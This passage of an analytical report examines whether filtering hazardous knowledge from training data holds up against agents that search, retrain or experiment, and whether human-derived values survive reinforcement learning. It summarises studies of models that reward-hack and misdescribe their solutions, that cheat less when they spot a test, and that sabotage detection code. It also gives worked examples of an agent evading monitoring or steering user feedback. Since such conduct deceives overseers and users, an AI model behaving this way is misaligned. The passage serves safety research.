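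*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in a single model and controlling access to it. Training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the company's servers insert at the start of a reply, and to refuse otherwise. Legitimate users lose less than they do with filtering, but the method gives up filtering's main benefit. The knowledge is still in the weights, so someone who downloaded or stole them could insert the marker themselves.

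*Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods as possible tools of censorship, argues that developers could also use filtering techniques to suppress a historical event or a political viewpoint. Other companies that trained on a filtered public dataset could unknowingly reproduce the same omissions in their own models. O'Brien and colleagues want the effects of filtering to be durable for safety, but that durability would also make censorship harder to undo. Publishing what a filter removes would help outsiders notice censorship, though for weapons-related text it could point attackers to useful material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their own filtered dataset as a precaution.

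### Quality filters and safety filters

Developers throw away most web text to improve the quality of their corpora. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that filtering stops helping when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the full sample if they trained on it for long enough.

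Large models benefited even from documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that.

For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that not filtering could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. That is over 300,000 times the compute I estimated for pretraining Kimi K2, so quality filters will remain useful for some time.

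Quality filters are meant to make a model better at everything, while safety filters are meant to make it worse at one thing, so the finding doesn't mean that safety filters will stop working. A quality filter becomes unnecessary once the model can pick out what is useful from bad text by itself, but more compute doesn't remove the reason for a safety filter. A safety filter can also remove much less text. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8 percent of their documents, while RefinedWeb, a standard quality filter that Mohri and colleagues tested, removes 87 percent of the tokens.

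Still, the result could cause two problems for safety filtering. If large models can learn from scrambled sentences, they may also learn from the fragments about a dangerous subject that a filter misses. And if developers relax their quality filters, they will have to run the safety filter on a much larger and messier collection. O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford both started with web text that had already been quality-filtered.

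### The assumption behind the experiments

Filtering a corpus works only if a model learns nearly everything relevant from text that developers can inspect beforehand. That was true in these experiments, except for the deliberate attacks, because the researchers chose all the training text in advance. Developers can also inspect mid-training data and demonstrations, even those written by another model, because they are fixed before the model trains on them. But developers can't inspect RL rollouts in advance, or web pages that an agent finds while it works.

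| Experiment | Largest model | Later training | RL | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Mid-training | None | Abstracts in the prompt, but no search |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Demonstrations of exam answers, chat and refusals | None | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | None described | None described | Left to future work |

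RL on unrelated tasks probably wouldn't restore the missing facts. Rewards are a very slow way to teach a model a fact it can't already recall, and in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, even extra training on Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. But if RL included access to a search engine or a laboratory, the environment could supply the facts.

The exams also measure whether a model can recall or recognise a fact, while an agent has to find information and use it over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts was easier than an agent's task because it gave the model the right passage and asked for a single answer. An agent trained on filtered data might fail to find the passage, or find it and not know enough to act on it. Or it might keep searching until it had filled the gaps.

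## Can an agent learn back what a filter removed?

An agent can often learn it back, provided its environment contains the missing knowledge or shows when a guess is right. The agent might read the material on the web while it works. Someone who has the weights might train the model on text they have gathered. RL might reward the model on tasks that need the missing knowledge, or an agent with a laboratory or a simulator might discover it again. Researchers have tested these four routes very unevenly:

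| Route | Where the knowledge comes from | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at the time of use | Web pages, databases, the agent's own notes | Strong for single questions, thin for long tasks |
| Further training on gathered text | Whatever someone collects | Strong, but only from small models |
| RL on tasks that reward the knowledge | The model's guesses and what the environment returns | Moderate for skills, very weak for isolated facts |
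| Rediscovery by experiment | Nature or a simulator | Strong in games, weak in physical science |

### What a filter costs an agent

Suppose a task needs five facts. An unfiltered agent that guesses each fact correctly with probability 0.9 gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so it needs about 1.7 attempts on average. A filtered agent that guesses each fact correctly with probability 0.1 needs 100,000 attempts on average.

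Those figures apply if the environment shows only whether the whole task succeeded. If it confirms each fact separately, the filtered agent can learn the facts one at a time, with about ten guesses for each, or 50 in total.

To compare the cases fairly, count every guess at a single fact, so that one full attempt is five guesses:

| What the environment confirms | Guesses, unfiltered | Guesses, filtered | Slowdown from the filter |
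|---|---|---|---|
| All five facts together | 8.5 | 500,000 | 59,000 times |
| Two facts together, then the other three | 6.6 | 3,200 | 490 times |
| Each fact separately | 5.6 | 50 | 9 times |

The filter removed the same knowledge in every row. The slowdown differs because of the feedback.

Reading shortens the search too. If the agent can look up three of the five facts, it has to guess only two, and the expected number of attempts falls from 100,000 to 100.

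With the same numbers, the filtered model would learn almost nothing from RL with a pass-or-fail reward, because only about one in 12,500 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The same is true of any task that the base model hardly ever completes. If the grader instead gave credit for each fact, a group of eight would have a 57 percent chance of including a correct guess at any given fact.

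The example favors the agent by assuming a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, which means there are only about ten plausible answers. If the chance were one in 10,000, the agent would need 50,000 guesses even with separate confirmation. The speed of feedback also matters. A program can test 50 guesses in seconds, but 50 week-long laboratory experiments run one after another would take almost a year, and the 100,000 needed without separate confirmation would take about 1,900 years.

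### What Composer found in the leftovers

When Composer 2.5 was trained to rebuild features that an agent had deleted from working programs, it sometimes recovered missing pieces from what remained in the environment, such as a cache file or compiled Java code. Cursor reports that these workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved.

Deleting the code had a weakness that filtering shares, because it removed the original but left material from which a skilled agent could work out what was missing. Composer did this with general programming skill, which no developer would want to remove from a coding model. The reward added to the problem, because a test that checks only whether the feature works rewards recovering old code as much as writing new code. This was not a test of filtering, since Composer already knew how to program and nobody had filtered its corpus to remove that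 skill.

Cursor can delete the cache files from its own sandboxes, but no developer can clear the internet or the scientific literature of everything that would help an agent reconstruct a subject filtered out of its training data.

### Reading what the corpus left out

Filtered models can use a passage that someone puts in front of them, as the Deep Ignorance experiments found. An agent would have to find the passage first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested that step, though with unlearned models instead of filtered ones. (This is Baicheng Chen, a different researcher from the two Chens mentioned earlier.) They made models forget facts about public figures or the contents of books, then gave them tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply, so a lower score means more forgetting:

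| Model | Public figures | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| Unlearned, without tools | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 |

On public figures, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. Tools narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to 6, with the original model still ahead at 74.6.

Chen and colleagues then used RL to train the model not to look for the answers. A second model judged each attempt, including the tool calls and what they returned. It gave a reward of 1 for a reply that revealed nothing, −0.5 for searching for the answer without finding it, and −2 for revealing it. With tools, the model's score on public figures fell from 68.6 to 47.5, close to its score without tools. Its score on related facts that it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

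This safeguard is useful for a company that runs its own model, but less useful for open-weight models, because it changes what the model tends to do without removing its ability to search. The attacker in the experiments controlled the prompts and tools but did not retrain the model. Retraining quickly undid other safeguards of this kind, such as refusals and circuit breaking, and would probably undo this one.

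An agent can also recover removed knowledge from its own notes. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) counts knowledge as removed only if the agent can't easily recover it from its weights, its stored memory or its tools. Once an agent saves a useful page to its notes, it no longer needs to search for it. In the same paper, unlearned models that had lost the real answer tended to invent one instead of declining to reply, so an evaluator who looked only for refusals would misjudge them.

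In a footnote to their paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that it matters little if an agent can read what anyone else can read, because a person with a search tool could use it without the model's help. By late 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the work with Stephen Casper, had changed his mind. He blamed the mistake on thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien already knows how to code, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock.

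That change of mind seems right. A search engine returns documents, whereas an agent can read hundreds of them, combine what they contain, plan the work and do parts of it. But finding a document is easier than knowing what to do with it. A specialist notices when two papers contradict each other, or when a method leaves out a step everyone in the field knows. A filtered agent might miss both. The most important open question about reading is how much this handicap would slow an agent over a task lasting days, which none of these experiments measured.

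### Training on gathered text

Further training is the most direct way to reverse a filter. Nobody disputes that it works on small models, but researchers disagree about how much effort it takes. Retraining the models in the published experiments took very little computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of collecting good text.

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of their pretraining compute. If that continues, the compute a developer needs for pretraining will grow faster than the compute an attacker needs for retraining. Models treated with unlearning lost their protection even faster as they grew, so filtering's advantage over unlearning increased with size. Glarou and Jaggi, who actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, found that in larger models they could make retraining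 harder while losing less of the knowledge they wanted to keep.

The reason filtered models resist retraining is in dispute. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the Deep Ignorance models' slow recovery need not come from the missing data, and that a lack of information in the weights doesn't guarantee slow recovery. Developers should therefore treat the published retraining figures as results of particular attacks, not as the minimum retraining an attacker would need.

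Agents could also make the text easier to collect. In 2025, assembling a dataset meant paying people to choose and check documents. An agent that can search, read and sort papers could do much of that work. A filtered agent would be poor at judging quality in the subject removed from its training data, but the attacker could use a different model for the sorting.

Developers may also put the knowledge back by accident. K2-Horizon's RL update skips the pages that tools return, but it does train on what the model writes after reading them. An agent often repeats the important parts of a page in its reasoning or answer, and if the answer earns a reward, the update makes those words more likely. Developers also save successful attempts and train later models on them, so a fact that the filter kept out of the corpus could enter the next model. Training on live use, as Cursor has done, would create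 the same problem with whatever users paste into their sessions.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

RL alone is a poor way to teach a model facts, but RL combined with a search tool could teach it to find facts and use them well. OpenAI tested such a combination in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with strong RL software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

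OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, and had cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues used RL to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on cybersecurity tasks, using the RL methods OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

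Overall, the retrained models performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the company's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the threshold in either subject. OpenAI then released the model.

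This result shouldn't be credited to the filter, because Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to put through the same training. The nearest comparison was o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology data. The two models performed about equally well in biology, so the halving had little visible effect, but the comparison doesn't show what the filter for hazardous material did.

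Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since having less of it had not noticeably hurt the model. But they didn't try this, and they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might bring further gains. The result also applies to one model from 2025, and a stronger model with the same gaps might make much better use of a browser.

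### When a skill comes back with general training

In October 2026, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, published a comparison that is more informative about skills. According to Moonshot's account, as summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased the training that followed pretraining, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks among the RL problems.

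For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. On its internal test of exploiting known flaws, the filtered version solved 81.0 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 percent for the version trained without these removals. The filtered version still outperformed its predecessor, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports.

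The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the gain in safety is smaller than it might seem. If all the tasks were equally hard, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54 percent of single attempts and the filtered version on about 43 percent, so the filtered version could match the other's overall success rate with one or two extra attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more attempts on some and might never solve others.

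This wasn't a pure test of pretraining filtering. In an announcement on its product site, Kimi, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including RL across hundreds of subjects. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original corpus.

Still, the result is what you'd expect from the five-fact example. Exploiting a flaw depends largely on reading code and predicting how it will behave, and ordinary programming tasks teach both. The computer also responds to each attempt within seconds. Filtering out descriptions of particular attacks leaves the model able to understand programs, and removing that ability would ruin it as a programmer. A filter is more likely to work in biology, because many biological facts don't follow from general principles and experiments are slow.

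### Discovering it again

People discovered every piece of hazardous knowledge, so a capable enough agent could in principle rediscover it. How soon this becomes practical depends on the subject.

In Go, an agent can learn back what a filter removed. AlphaGo Zero learned without seeing any human games, so a filter that removed every book about Go would not have slowed it. Mathematics is nearly as easy to rediscover, because a model can reason from what it knows and a proof checker can confirm each step. A model that can prove new theorems could probably also prove an old one that a filter had removed from its training data.

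Physical science is harder to relearn because an agent often can't determine by reasoning alone which of many plausible values is right. It has to run experiments, which require materials, equipment and time. A simulator is faster but helps only where it is accurate, and people build accurate simulators from knowledge they already have.

A fair test would need a model that had never read about a discovery but knew the science that came before it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes several such models, trained only on old documents. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Researchers could give it the results of later experiments, or let it choose experiments in a simulator, and see whether it worked out something that scientists discovered after 1930, such as the structure of DNA.

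To keep later knowledge out, Talkie's developers converted scanned pages to text with older software, because newer AI-based tools can insert modern facts by mistake. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is no substitute, because it doesn't reliably stop using what it knows. Testing whether models trained only on old text can rediscover later knowledge is still only a proposal, and a failure by Talkie would be hard to interpret. Talkie has 13 billion weights and an unusually small corpus, so it might be too weak to rediscover much, while a stronger model might succeed.

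### Why Anthropic decided against filtering for biology

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that people can't extract knowledge a model never had, even by jailbreaking it or stealing its weights.

Deciding how much to remove was difficult. When Anthropic filtered out only text directly about these weapons, the models' abilities in the area fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing a very large part of the biology and chemistry text, which would make the models much less useful to scientists.

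Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they remember. Anthropic had tried filtering related data too, but it didn't provide enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that monitor requests and replies, because it can update them as soon as someone finds a new way around them.

Wei limited the conclusion to this case. Filtering might be worthwhile for material with few beneficial uses, such as papers on how developers monitor and control AI systems.

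O'Brien welcomed the account but thought that people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. Wei had given no figures, so O'Brien asked what the experiments had involved:

- Did Anthropic use a simple word list or a filter with several stages?
- How much harmless knowledge did the models lose for each reduction in dangerous ability?
- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
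- Did the tests ask textbook questions, or did they require models to act as agents?
- Had Anthropic run these experiments at all, or was it extrapolating from simpler ones?

The question about replacement documents matters because adding extra general biology in place of the removed text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in O'Brien's experiments. If Anthropic had not replaced the text it removed, it might have overestimated the damage from filtering.

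To keep the benefits for science, O'Brien proposed a division much like Rathi and Radford's, with a filtered model for the public and a full version for registered users such as biologists. The company would split the two versions after mid-training. More than 99 percent of users would get the filtered version, which might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The plan works because a filtered model can learn the missing subject later, which is also why an attacker can undo the filter. The company would also have to check its users carefully and guard the full version's weights, which would contain everything the filter was meant to remove.

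Wei and O'Brien disagree most about open-weight models. Wei was comparing filtering with classifiers that run on Anthropic's own servers, but a developer can't impose those classifiers on a model that people download. O'Brien argued that filtering deserved more research for this reason, even if companies like Anthropic had something better.

By late 2026 O'Brien was more worried about relying on filtering for open models too. He thought the Deep Ignorance paper had been too optimistic, and that aggressive filtering might work for a while but would fail as models improved. A lasting solution would also have to stop a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it from supplied text, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

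Wei's case is persuasive for a company that hosts a model with search tools, because the company needs to control what the model reads and writes anyway. Without the results behind it, the case is less persuasive about filtering in general. A filter can still help a company with good controls on reading, because those controls can fail. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 100, and the filtered model lacks the knowledge to help with half of those it misses. The filter then halves the remaining harm, but only if the agent can't look up the answer, so the benefit depends on screening what the agent reads.

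### What would have to go with a filter

A developer who filters the corpus would also need to screen everything the model trains on afterwards, including mid-training data, demonstrations, RL tasks, saved attempts and users' sessions. Moonshot, for example, removed security tasks from RL. The modest effect suggests that removing tasks by subject will not prevent abilities that develop from general training.

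Screening retrieved text means running a classifier on each page before the agent reads it. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless pages and an agent reads 200 pages for a task, it will block at least one harmless page in about 87 percent of tasks. Missing an ordinary page usually does little harm, but the mistakes would mostly affect biologists and security researchers, whose harmless reading looks most like hazardous material.

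Classifiers that screen requests and replies would have to follow whole tasks, because someone can divide a harmful project into steps that each look harmless, and an agent may divide the work up by itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the judge examined the agent's searches and their results as well as the final reply, which is one possible approach.

Limits on tools and laboratories would restrict the feedback an agent learns from. In the five-fact example, the filtered agent needed only 50 guesses because something confirmed each one. A laboratory that takes orders from software could require a person's approval for sensitive experiments, limit how many an agent may run, and look for a series of requests that together amount to a search. A week's delay between experiments would hardly affect a scientist with one good hypothesis, but it would greatly slow an agent that has to try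 thousands of possibilities.

Finally, developers would need to test the model again after each update, with the tools and notes it will have in use. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that removing knowledge from several independent agents at once, and keeping it out through later updates to a system, remains an unsolved problem. For an open-weight model, the tests should include retraining by a capable attacker, as OpenAI's did, because the developer can't take the model back after release. A filter is most useful if the developer also trains an unfiltered version for comparison, at least at a smaller scale, because otherwise nobody can tell what the filter did.

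### Which threats a filter still slows

A filter helps most against people with little expertise and few resources. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model that has no access to search can't extract facts it never learned. Someone who downloads a filtered model and runs it offline has to find the right text and train on it, or at least know what to put in the prompt. A filter also remains effective when a user with no harmful intent retrains the model for some other purpose.

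A filter slows a well-funded group much less, because such a group can pay experts to collect the removed text and the computing costs are small. A filter also does little to stop an agent with free access to the web from learning material that is easy to find there, or to prevent misuse of software skills that a model learns from ordinary programming.

The filter regains some of its value where knowledge is hard to find and experiments are slow or expensive. It could also help where a wrong guess might expose the agent. Suppose an agent tries to evade its developer's monitoring but has never read how such monitoring works, and each wrong guess carries a 1 percent chance of detection. If it gets separate confirmation of each of the five facts, it will make about 45 wrong guesses, and the monitors will catch it about 36 percent of the time. If it learns only whether the whole plan worked,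 they will almost certainly catch it before it finds a plan that works. A search engine that returned the papers on monitoring would remove most of the filter's protection.

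## Do values and readable reasoning from human text survive reinforcement learning?

Values and readable reasoning from human text have mostly survived the amount of RL that developers have used so far, but rewards can damage both. In one Google training run, a misplaced penalty more than tripled the share of a model's cheating that it didn't mention. Nobody knows how much would survive in an agent that learned nearly everything from experience.

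Human text gives a model much of what makes it safe to work with, as well as the dangerous knowledge that filtering is meant to remove.

### What a model inherits besides facts

A language model learns human concepts from its corpus. It has read "exhausted", "fair" and "without permission" in millions of contexts, so a user can rely on those words without defining them. It also picks up human dispositions, such as apologising for a mistake or hesitating to hurt someone. Because it learns to write before it learns to solve hard problems, it works through those problems in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a safety opportunity, because people can read the reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile.

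Human concepts are probably the hardest of these for RL to remove, because a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information and RL tends to leave a model close to where it started. But an agent that keeps human concepts can still succeed in ways unfamiliar to people. AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. People could study AlphaZero's strategies because every move was visible on the board, and Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs, but an unfamiliar strategy for running a company would be much harder to check.

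Dispositions are less secure, because RL acts on them directly. If lying to a customer earns a higher reward, lying becomes more likely. Readable reasoning can also be lost, because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the words before it keep their usual meaning. If some private shorthand tends to come before correct answers, RL will reinforce it.

### Silver and Sutton's safety case

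Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that moves away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits.

One safety benefit of learning from experience is that an agent could adapt to events its training didn't prepare it for, such as a pandemic or a broken machine, which a fixed model can't do. It could also notice that its behaviour was causing "human concern, dissatisfaction, or distress" and change course. But whether adaptation is safe depends on the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn to get around malfunctioning hardware, and an agent with a bad reward could use the same skill to get around a safety control.

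Another benefit is that people could correct the reward. In Silver and Sutton's fitness example, the agent learns to increase a reward computed from measurements, and the user's feedback adjusts that reward.

Suppose the reward starts at one point per thousand steps a day, and a complaint of exhaustion changes it to half a point per thousand steps plus three points per hour of sleep:

| Daily plan | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
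|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep | 20 | 25 |
| 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep | 10 | 29 |

The agent starts with the hard plan and switches to the gentle one after a single complaint. Silver and Sutton think the same process could stop an agent told to make paperclips from using up the Earth's resources. They compare it to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone games the system. They add that it can't guarantee an agent perfectly aligned with what people actually want.

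Their last argument is that acting in the physical world takes time. Even a new drug designed by an AI still needs trials that can't be finished overnight, and this delay may act as "a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

The brake would work in medicine, but not in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check an attempt within seconds. It would also slow corrections. If an exercise plan damages a user's knees over five years, the user complains after five years of training on the wrong reward have already taken place.

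### Why Byrnes thinks the plan fails

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on aligning RL agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly through RL. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die, which would cooperate only as long as that benefits it.

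Part of Byrnes's argument is about reward hacking. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could even force the user to exercise. Adjusting the reward helps only if some version of it is safe, and Byrnes thinks none of the available ones would be. He calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

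The agent might also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. It can't collect the reward for a plan it hasn't carried out, so it chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how good each one is. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would feel rewarding, but they act on their learned judgement instead. That is wise for people, but a developer would worry about an agent that acted against its reward in the same way. The reward can correct a bad estimate after the agent acts, but by then the agent may have copied itself to a computer its developers don't control.

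Byrnes doesn't expect knowledge of people to make an RL agent kind. Suppose the agent sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream. It learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to want ice cream or to care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people have social drives that make them care about others and want to fit in. The agent would need something similar in its reward, and nobody knows how to write it.

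Pretraining turns what a language model observes directly into behaviour. A model that learns which word a considerate person would write next becomes more likely to write that word itself. Byrnes accepts a model's kindness as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, because the model inherited its behaviour from people. He doesn't think kindness is evidence of this in an agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from RL.

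His objection is therefore strongest against designs like Oak Lab's, whose algorithms are meant to run from the start of training. It is weaker against an agent that begins as a language model, and Silver and Sutton say today's technology is a good enough foundation. In a discussion of the post, Byrnes calls this difference important. He says most of the behaviour of 2025's language models came from pretraining, with "a bit of RL sprinkled on top", whereas he is writing about agents that get nearly all of their behaviour from RL. No one has built a general agent of that kind, so his prediction remains untested.

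In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that RL rewards are written in code, not natural language, which makes it hard to specify what people mean. That is only partly true of current training. Olmo 3's chat rewards come from another language model, which can recognise an unhelpful reply without anyone writing a formula for it. But such graders can be fooled. In the Language Self-Play experiments, a model trained on one grader's scores learned to answer most requests in Python. A language model's judgement also comes from human text, so using one as a grader keeps the influence of that text in training.

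Byrnes thinks a good reward probably exists, perhaps one modelled on human social drives. He also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. That would give an agent less reason to seize control, but it would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### An agent that influences its own feedback

The fitness agent is a good test of both arguments. Suppose it plans ten days in advance and values only steps. If the user complains after the first day and the agent switches to the gentle plan, the user will take 20,000 + 9 × 10,000 = 110,000 steps. If the user never complains, the total will be 200,000, so preventing the complaint gains the agent 90,000 steps. To prevent it, the agent could tell the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress, or ask for feedback only after a good night's sleep. The upper level would then receive positive reports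 and leave the faulty reward unchanged.

Silver and Sutton note that their scheme can also be seen as making user feedback the agent's overall objective. That makes the problem worse, because the agent is then rewarded for a better report even if the user is no fitter. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. If it happens to ask at different times of day and gets better reports in the morning, ordinary RL will teach it to ask in the morning.

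Silver and Sutton's scheme can fix a mistake that the user notices and reports honestly. Byrnes is right that it has no protection against an agent that changes what the user notices or reports. A second source of information, such as a doctor's examination, would help as long as the agent couldn't influence that too. For example, when Composer learned to avoid bad scores, Cursor's staff noticed that its editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

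Byrnes accepts that corrections like Cursor's work for now. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward or the environment and try again. He expects this to stop working once an agent is good enough at planning to treat the correction as an obstacle. One commenter on his post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable AI, in which case the safety tools would be ready in time. Another expected the fixes to work in every case developers test until they encounter one where the fixes fail.

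Recent improvements don't settle the question. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Byrnes predicted this in the 2025 discussion, where he expected the companies to fix the lying and cheating of OpenAI's o3 very soon, without any new ideas.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 points to a possible problem with such improvements. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

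Fable 5.2 may have learned to behave better when there are signs that it is being tested, which would make test results look better than its behaviour in ordinary use. Another, more innocent explanation is that the extra line hints that cheating is unwelcome, and the newer model is better at taking hints. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results "very tentative". Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for the next most honest model. But in some of the attempts where it cheated, it also misdescribed its solution, claiming to use different numbers from the ones in its code.

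### When cheating spreads

Training on a reward can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also behaves worse in other ways.

Researchers began with a pretrained model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit early with a code that the testing software counts as a pass. They then trained the model with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because these tricks worked there.

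The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it got worse on every test of other misbehaviour, although training had not rewarded any of it. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to look well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

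Ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in chat, only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were more effective:

- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- using more varied safety training, so that it covered more than ordinary chat
- telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues call inoculation prompting

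With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Permission changes what the cheating implies about the model. Bluffing at poker, for instance, is weak evidence that someone lies at work, because the game allows it. In human writing, people who cheat against the rules often do other bad things too, and a model trained on that writing seems to learn the connection. When RL teaches the model to cheat, it also picks up the other bad behaviour it associates with cheats.

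If that explanation is right, the spread of misbehaviour is a sign that associations from human text survive RL. These associations can make a small fault grow into a general one, but they also give developers a simple way to contain it, which is to tell the model that cheating is allowed. An agent that had never learned from human text might cheat without becoming worse in other ways, but it wouldn't understand such a statement.

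The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers picked environments that were easy to cheat in and described the tricks beforehand. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doubts that recent incidents come from models with a consistent hidden plan. He thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval. But he warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way, and that telling the two apart will matter more as developers train models on longer tasks.

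Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, so that developers could remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms.

Developers can also try to give a model better dispositions before RL begins. Removing toxic text did not make a model's good behaviour last, but adding text about well-behaved AI looks more promising. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to themselves. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31 percent, while adding synthetic stories and articles about AIs behaving well,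 equal to about 1 percent of the training data, lowered it to 9 percent. The gain was just as large on questions that the added text didn't cover (from 40 to 6 percent). After further training on demonstrations and preferences, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the one with the added text. The effect therefore lasted through later training, but that training included no large-scale RL. The tests also measured which answer a model picked, not how it acted as an agent with something to gain from misbehaving.

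### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

If training penalises a model for writing "I'll just make the test pass" before it cheats, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

Google did this by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating also reached the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training:

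- words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning
- signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent
- the share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent

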